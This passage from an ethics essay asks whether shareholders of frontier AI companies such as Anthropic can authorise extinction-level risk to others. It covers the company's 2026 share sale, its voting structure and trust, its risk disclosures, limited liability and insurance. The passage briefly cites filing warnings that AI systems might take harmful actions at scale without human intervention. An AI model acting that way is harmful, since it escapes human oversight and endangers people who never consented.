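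This is a reason to think the public isn't being irrational, but it doesn't support the Dutch rule, which is a formula based only on the number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues conclude that policymakers shouldn't use any such formula. Their account also gives no special reason to fear extinction, because nobody would be left to heed the warning. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths needs a different reason, such as the loss of a community or of future generations.

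### What a defender can take from the conflicts

A defender of pooling could point out that the experiments, surveys and safety rules often conflict. HSE lets large benefits justify a risk between its upper and lower limits, but Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants didn't accept more risk from more beneficial activities. Nearly half of the people who read the bicycle story without legal instruction would have made a careful cyclist pay, although an American court wouldn't. The number of deaths is crucial under the Dutch rule, but the women in Slovic's study hardly considered it when deciding what to prevent.

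If the defender concludes that the public has no settled view for the dam to violate, she can no longer appeal to a settled public view that driving is permissible at its present level of risk. Many of the people whose acceptance of driving she relies on would apparently like the roads to be several times safer. She could instead appeal to a moral theory of why people may drive, but the main theories give no weight to the number of investors.

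The evidence is also less divided about the dam than about risk in general. The town bears a danger far above HSE's limit for any member of the public, gets none of the benefit and imposes no similar danger on the owners. Sanders and colleagues' participants were most willing to impose liability in the chemical spill story, which is the closest to this case, and 44% of them still imposed it after learning that the law required negligence.

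## Who owns, controls and bears the risk of frontier AI

In the dam example, we can stipulate that a million people own the company, that it acts for them, and that the town imposes no similar risk in return. For AI companies, these are questions of fact, and some of the answers changed in 2026, when two developers sold shares to the public for the first time.

### How many people own AI companies

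One of the two was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a notice of 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That beat the record of $75 billion set in June by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company.

Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20% of Anthropic's shares were for ordinary members of the public. Those shares were worth at most about $16 billion. If the average buyer spent $5,000, up to roughly three million people bought in.

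Many more people will soon own part of Anthropic through funds, because the company joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies, on 21 December. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), more than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track this index. If they buy $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, a $10,000 investment in such a fund will include about $75 of Anthropic stock. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion in purchases, which would double that amount.

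Nobody seems to have counted the people who own shares in AI developers, but surveys have estimated how many people own any shares at all. The Motley Fool reports Gallup's finding that 58% of American adults did in April 2026, including those who held shares through mutual funds or retirement accounts. ICI's *The United States at 250* gives a similar figure, nearly six in ten households.

That makes about 155 million Americans. Most of them probably own a little of at least one frontier developer, because broad American funds hold Google's parent company. Google and Amazon also hold shares in Anthropic. So the earlier estimate of 100 million investors was reasonable, and using 155 million wouldn't change the result much. Their road permissions would cover about 21,900 expected deaths a year, and a 1% risk of extinction would still be about 3,700 times too large. Someone whose fund holds several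 AI developers would also have to divide her permission among them.

Most of the shares belong to far fewer people. The Motley Fool notes that the richest 1% of Americans own more stock than the bottom 90% combined. Anthropic's seven co-founders have about 240 million shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion altogether, which is more than the company sold to the public. Under the pooling argument, each person contributes one permission however many shares they own, so the founders would contribute only seven.

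Many of the 155 million may also not have chosen to invest in AI. In February 2026, 39% of respondents to Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) said they owned individual stocks. The Federal Reserve found in 2025 that 61% of adults had a retirement account, while only 37% had investments outside one. Many people therefore own shares only through a retirement account, where they might choose a fund but seldom choose the companies in it.

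A fund that tracks an index doesn't choose the companies either. Nasdaq's fast-track rule lets a new company into its index within weeks, and funds that track the index then have to buy the shares regardless of price. Under the S&P 500's slower rule, funds may have to wait at least 12 months to buy Anthropic's shares and might never own them (Terzo, 2026, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*).

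Suppose two colleagues have the same opinion of AI, or none, and one picks a Nasdaq-100 fund for her pension while the other picks an S&P 500 fund. On 21 December the first colleague becomes a part-owner of Anthropic. It is hard to believe that she alone thereby gives the company permission to endanger other people. Anyone who chooses a fund arguably accepts whatever it buys. That is a good reason why she can't complain if Anthropic's shares fall, but a much weaker reason to think that she authorised a risk to strangers.

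### Who decides

Even investors who deliberately choose Anthropic get very little say in what it does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | At most 49.9% between them | Yes |
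| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A small exception applies if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their Class F share, in which case its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the number of co-founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days, but the trust would still elect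 most of the board.

The trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Its power is somewhat less secure than the table suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats before the listing, but one of the four was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The public shareholders cannot do so on their own.

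OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June without deciding when to go ahead, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and since a reorganisation in 2025 a nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of the business.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter (2026) point out that both companies are unusual. Each raises billions from investors who want a profit, then lets "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of that profit to give up so that AI benefits humanity. The only earlier example Fried and Reiter know of is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board could overrule it to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission.

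In 2021 this board announced that it would not renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board therefore harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

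They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part because of its safety mission. The attempt nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. Altman got his job back, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually started potential competitors. In 2025 OpenAI tried to reduce the guardians' power, but regulators in Delaware and California still oversee it because of its nonprofit origins.

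Anthropic's investors had more protection when Fried and Reiter wrote in May, because a large enough majority of them could remove the guardians, although the company hadn't published the full terms. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". It reduces the risk the guardians pose to investors, but also their ability to protect anyone else.

Three companies are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter admit they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society. Their description of the guardians is more useful here than their prediction. They call the guardians "agents without principals" because nobody can hold them to account. But the pooling argument works only if the company's authority comes from its investors.

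Most critics of guardians expect them to do too little and to give in whenever the company needs money. If those critics are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to being their investors' agents. The premise that the companies are agents is therefore most plausible if the arrangements meant to protect the public don't work.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its public purpose. Directors can consider those people's interests without having their permission for anything, even if, as a defender might argue, this duty means that the company acts for them too. A dam company that had to consider the town's interests would still be running the dam without the town's agreement.

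### Whether buying a share is enough

A defender can reply that people often authorise things they can't control. A patient can't direct her surgeon once she is unconscious, but she has still authorised the operation. Anthropic's investors likewise bought their shares when they knew, or could have known, how few votes they were getting.

A patient can prevent an operation by refusing to sign the consent form, and a woman who hires a driver can tell him to stop the car. A single investor can't stop Anthropic in either way. If she refuses to buy shares, somebody else buys them. If she invests and then changes her mind, she can only sell to another investor, and the company keeps the money. Even if every public shareholder voted to stop training a new model, Anthropic could carry on, so its freedom to take the risk doesn't depend on their continuing permission.

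The defender could point to their power as a group, since a company that nobody will fund can't build much. That is a fair point about how to stop an AI company, and it also applies to banks, customers and chip suppliers, but being able to withhold money from a project doesn't give people the right to approve the danger it poses to others. The million motorists could bankrupt the dam company by refusing to invest, but they still would have no right to accept the risk on the town's behalf.

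Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. The risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The strategist Brian Mulberry tells Ortutay that such openness lets people understand the risks before deciding whether to take part. On this view, buying a share after reading the warnings is enough to authorise the risk.

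Few buyers can have read them all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. It would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. People who get the shares through an index fund have no reason to open it.

Opinions differ on how candid Anthropic's warnings are. Mowshowitz thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thinks the warnings may be the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public. Both could be right, since a warning can be extraordinary for a share prospectus and still sound mild from a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

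Even if the warnings were perfectly frank and every investor read them in full, they would still mainly describe what the investor could lose. Anthropic says, for example, that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and new regulations that would hurt Anthropic's business. Someone who buys the shares after reading this accepts a risk to her own money.

Once she knows about the danger to others, she can no longer plead ignorance, just as the pond owners can't once they have the engineer's map. Knowing makes her more responsible for a disaster, but it doesn't give her any more right to expose other people to one, which is what a defender needs.

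### Whether everyone shares the risk

The dam may be an unfair comparison in one respect, because its owners live somewhere else, while AI developers and their investors would die in an extinction along with everybody else. Rival developers also endanger one another. Many people use AI, and its benefits could eventually reach everyone. A defender of AI development could therefore argue that AI is more like traffic, where people impose risks on each other and nearly all of them benefit.

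It matters that developers are in danger themselves, because this gives them a reason to be careful and makes it harder to accuse them of gambling only with other people's lives. But being exposed to the risk they create is different from having others impose a similar risk on them in return. A pilot is nearly always aboard the plane he crashes, but in Fletcher's example the plane's owner still has to pay for the damage to the house. If the dam's owners all moved into the town, the residents would be no safer unless the move made the owners more careful.

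The comparison is as generous as possible if we count all the danger that other road users impose on AI investors. At the current rate of road deaths, the world's traffic gives an average person about a 1 in 7,070 chance of dying each year. A company that imposed a 1% yearly chance of extinction would endanger that person about 70 times as much as all the world's road users combined.

Rival developers do impose similar risks on one another. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 1% chance of killing everyone. An engineer at one company then faces about a 3.9% risk from the other four, and perhaps she has no complaint against them, since she is doing the same to them. A farmer who has nothing to do with AI faces a 4.9% risk from all five and imposes none in return. Like Fletcher's community of explosives firms, the developers can cancel only their claims against one another.

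Rivalry may also increase the danger. Each developer can say that if it stops, the others will take its place. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a more cautious company gives up, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down alone. This may explain why no developer stops, but every pond owner on the hillside could give the same excuse.

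Users are in a different position from developers. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a week's meals doesn't expose anybody to a catastrophe. She does help to pay for the next system. Anthropic's customers paid it $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But a train passenger also helps to pay for the railway, and she doesn't endanger the people beside the track as the operator does. Some users are dangerous in their own right, such as those who use AI to write malware, but other users don't lose their claims because of them.

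Using AI might at most weaken a person's own complaint, as visiting a zoo weakens a visitor's claim if an animal mauls him. Even that is doubtful, because people can avoid the zoo's danger by staying home, but giving up chatbots doesn't make a person any less exposed to an AI catastrophe.

Almost any adult can take up driving, but hardly anyone can build frontier AI. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the equal freedom to build such systems is of practical use to almost no one. This difference weakens a reply that a defender might make, which is that people think driving is permissible even though it exposes pedestrians who never drive to risk.

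The claim about benefits is the strongest part of the case, but it isn't really about reciprocity. If AI cures diseases for everyone, that might justify some risk on Hansson's or a contractualist's view, whoever owns the companies. It is also uncertain who will benefit. Anthropic warns investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

Many people neither use AI nor own any of it. About 42% of American adults own no shares. The 155 million who do are less than 2% of the world's population, and most people would still own none even if there were several times as many investors elsewhere. Some people without shares use AI, but babies and subsistence farmers without an internet connection don't. They might one day benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover. For now, they bear the same risk of extinction as Anthropic's founders without getting a vote,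 a dividend or a product, and they can't avoid it by declining to take part.

### What shareholders can lose

Permission to drive comes with duties. If a driver carelessly runs someone over, she may owe full damages, even if they exceed everything she owns. In most places she must also carry insurance, so that her victim's compensation doesn't depend on her savings.

A shareholder has *limited liability*, which means she can lose only what she paid for her shares. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at $83 each can lose at most $8,300, whatever the company does. The investors in the pooling argument would therefore be handing over a motorist's permission to impose risk without the duty to pay for harm that goes with it.

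A defender can reply that the duty passes to the company, which has much more money than any motorist. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes putting AI agents inside their own limited companies, points out that limited liability doesn't mean no liability. Existing legal doctrines can sometimes make a company's owners liable too, but they are more likely to reach an owner who controls the company than a pension saver who doesn't know she owns part of it.

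Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, and the sale brought in another $79 billion before fees. If a court awarded $5 million for each death, as in the dam example, that $210 billion would cover 42,000 deaths. If an accident killed a million people, the damages would be $5 trillion, and the company could pay about 4% of them, assuming it owed nothing to anyone else.

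The shortfall also gives a company less reason to be careful. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI that gives legal advice, calls this the *judgment-proof problem*. A business that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will tend to ignore any liability beyond its assets. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the chance of the million-death accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save Anthropic only $2.1 billion in expected damages. A company that considered only its liability would refuse to spend $3 billion on the measure. Its founders may well care about more than liability, but then the public depends on their conscience for protection rather than on the law of damages.

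*How to Count AIs* notes that people generally regard limited liability as a subsidy to entrepreneurship that benefits society. That is a sensible reason to have it, since hardly anyone would buy a share in a railway if they could lose their house over a derailment. But when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, its victims provide part of the subsidy, and for frontier AI those victims could include people who never invested in anything.

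### Whether insurance or new rules could close the gap

Motorists solve a smaller version of this problem with insurance. AI companies can buy insurance too, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. But Anthropic tells investors that the harm from a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry.

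*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making developers' liability strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, the law would cap total liability, and only the developer would owe compensation. Nuclear power stations operate under similar rules in many countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), on liability for AI harm that crosses borders, cites a report that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance.

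Such a scheme could do some good before any accident, because an insurer that might have to pay out billions has a reason to inspect developers and charge reckless ones more. It would also help victims of a medium-sized disaster, who might otherwise spend years trying to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. But victims would bear any loss above the cap unless the state paid. As with Dales's pollution rights, the developer's legal permission would come from the authority that set the limit, not from its investors.

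Another solution would be to make shareholders pay in proportion to what they own. *How to Count AIs* doesn't propose this for ordinary companies, but it allows that experience might justify passing more liability through to the owners of the companies it focuses on. A defender of pooling should find the idea attractive, because investors who lend a company their permission to endanger people could reasonably take on the motorist's duty as well.

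Making shareholders pay damages in proportion to their shares might work for an accident that killed a million people. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. Damages of $5 trillion would then come to roughly $295 a share. The woman with $75 of Anthropic in her index fund would owe about $270, which she could probably pay. Each co-founder would owe about $70 billion and probably couldn't pay it, since the shares would by then be nearly worthless.

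If the accident killed a tenth of humanity, the bill would be about $240,000 per share. The same woman would owe more than $200,000 on her $75 stake, and the total bill for all shareholders would be many times what the world produces in a year. She would presumably switch to another fund once she learned of the rule.
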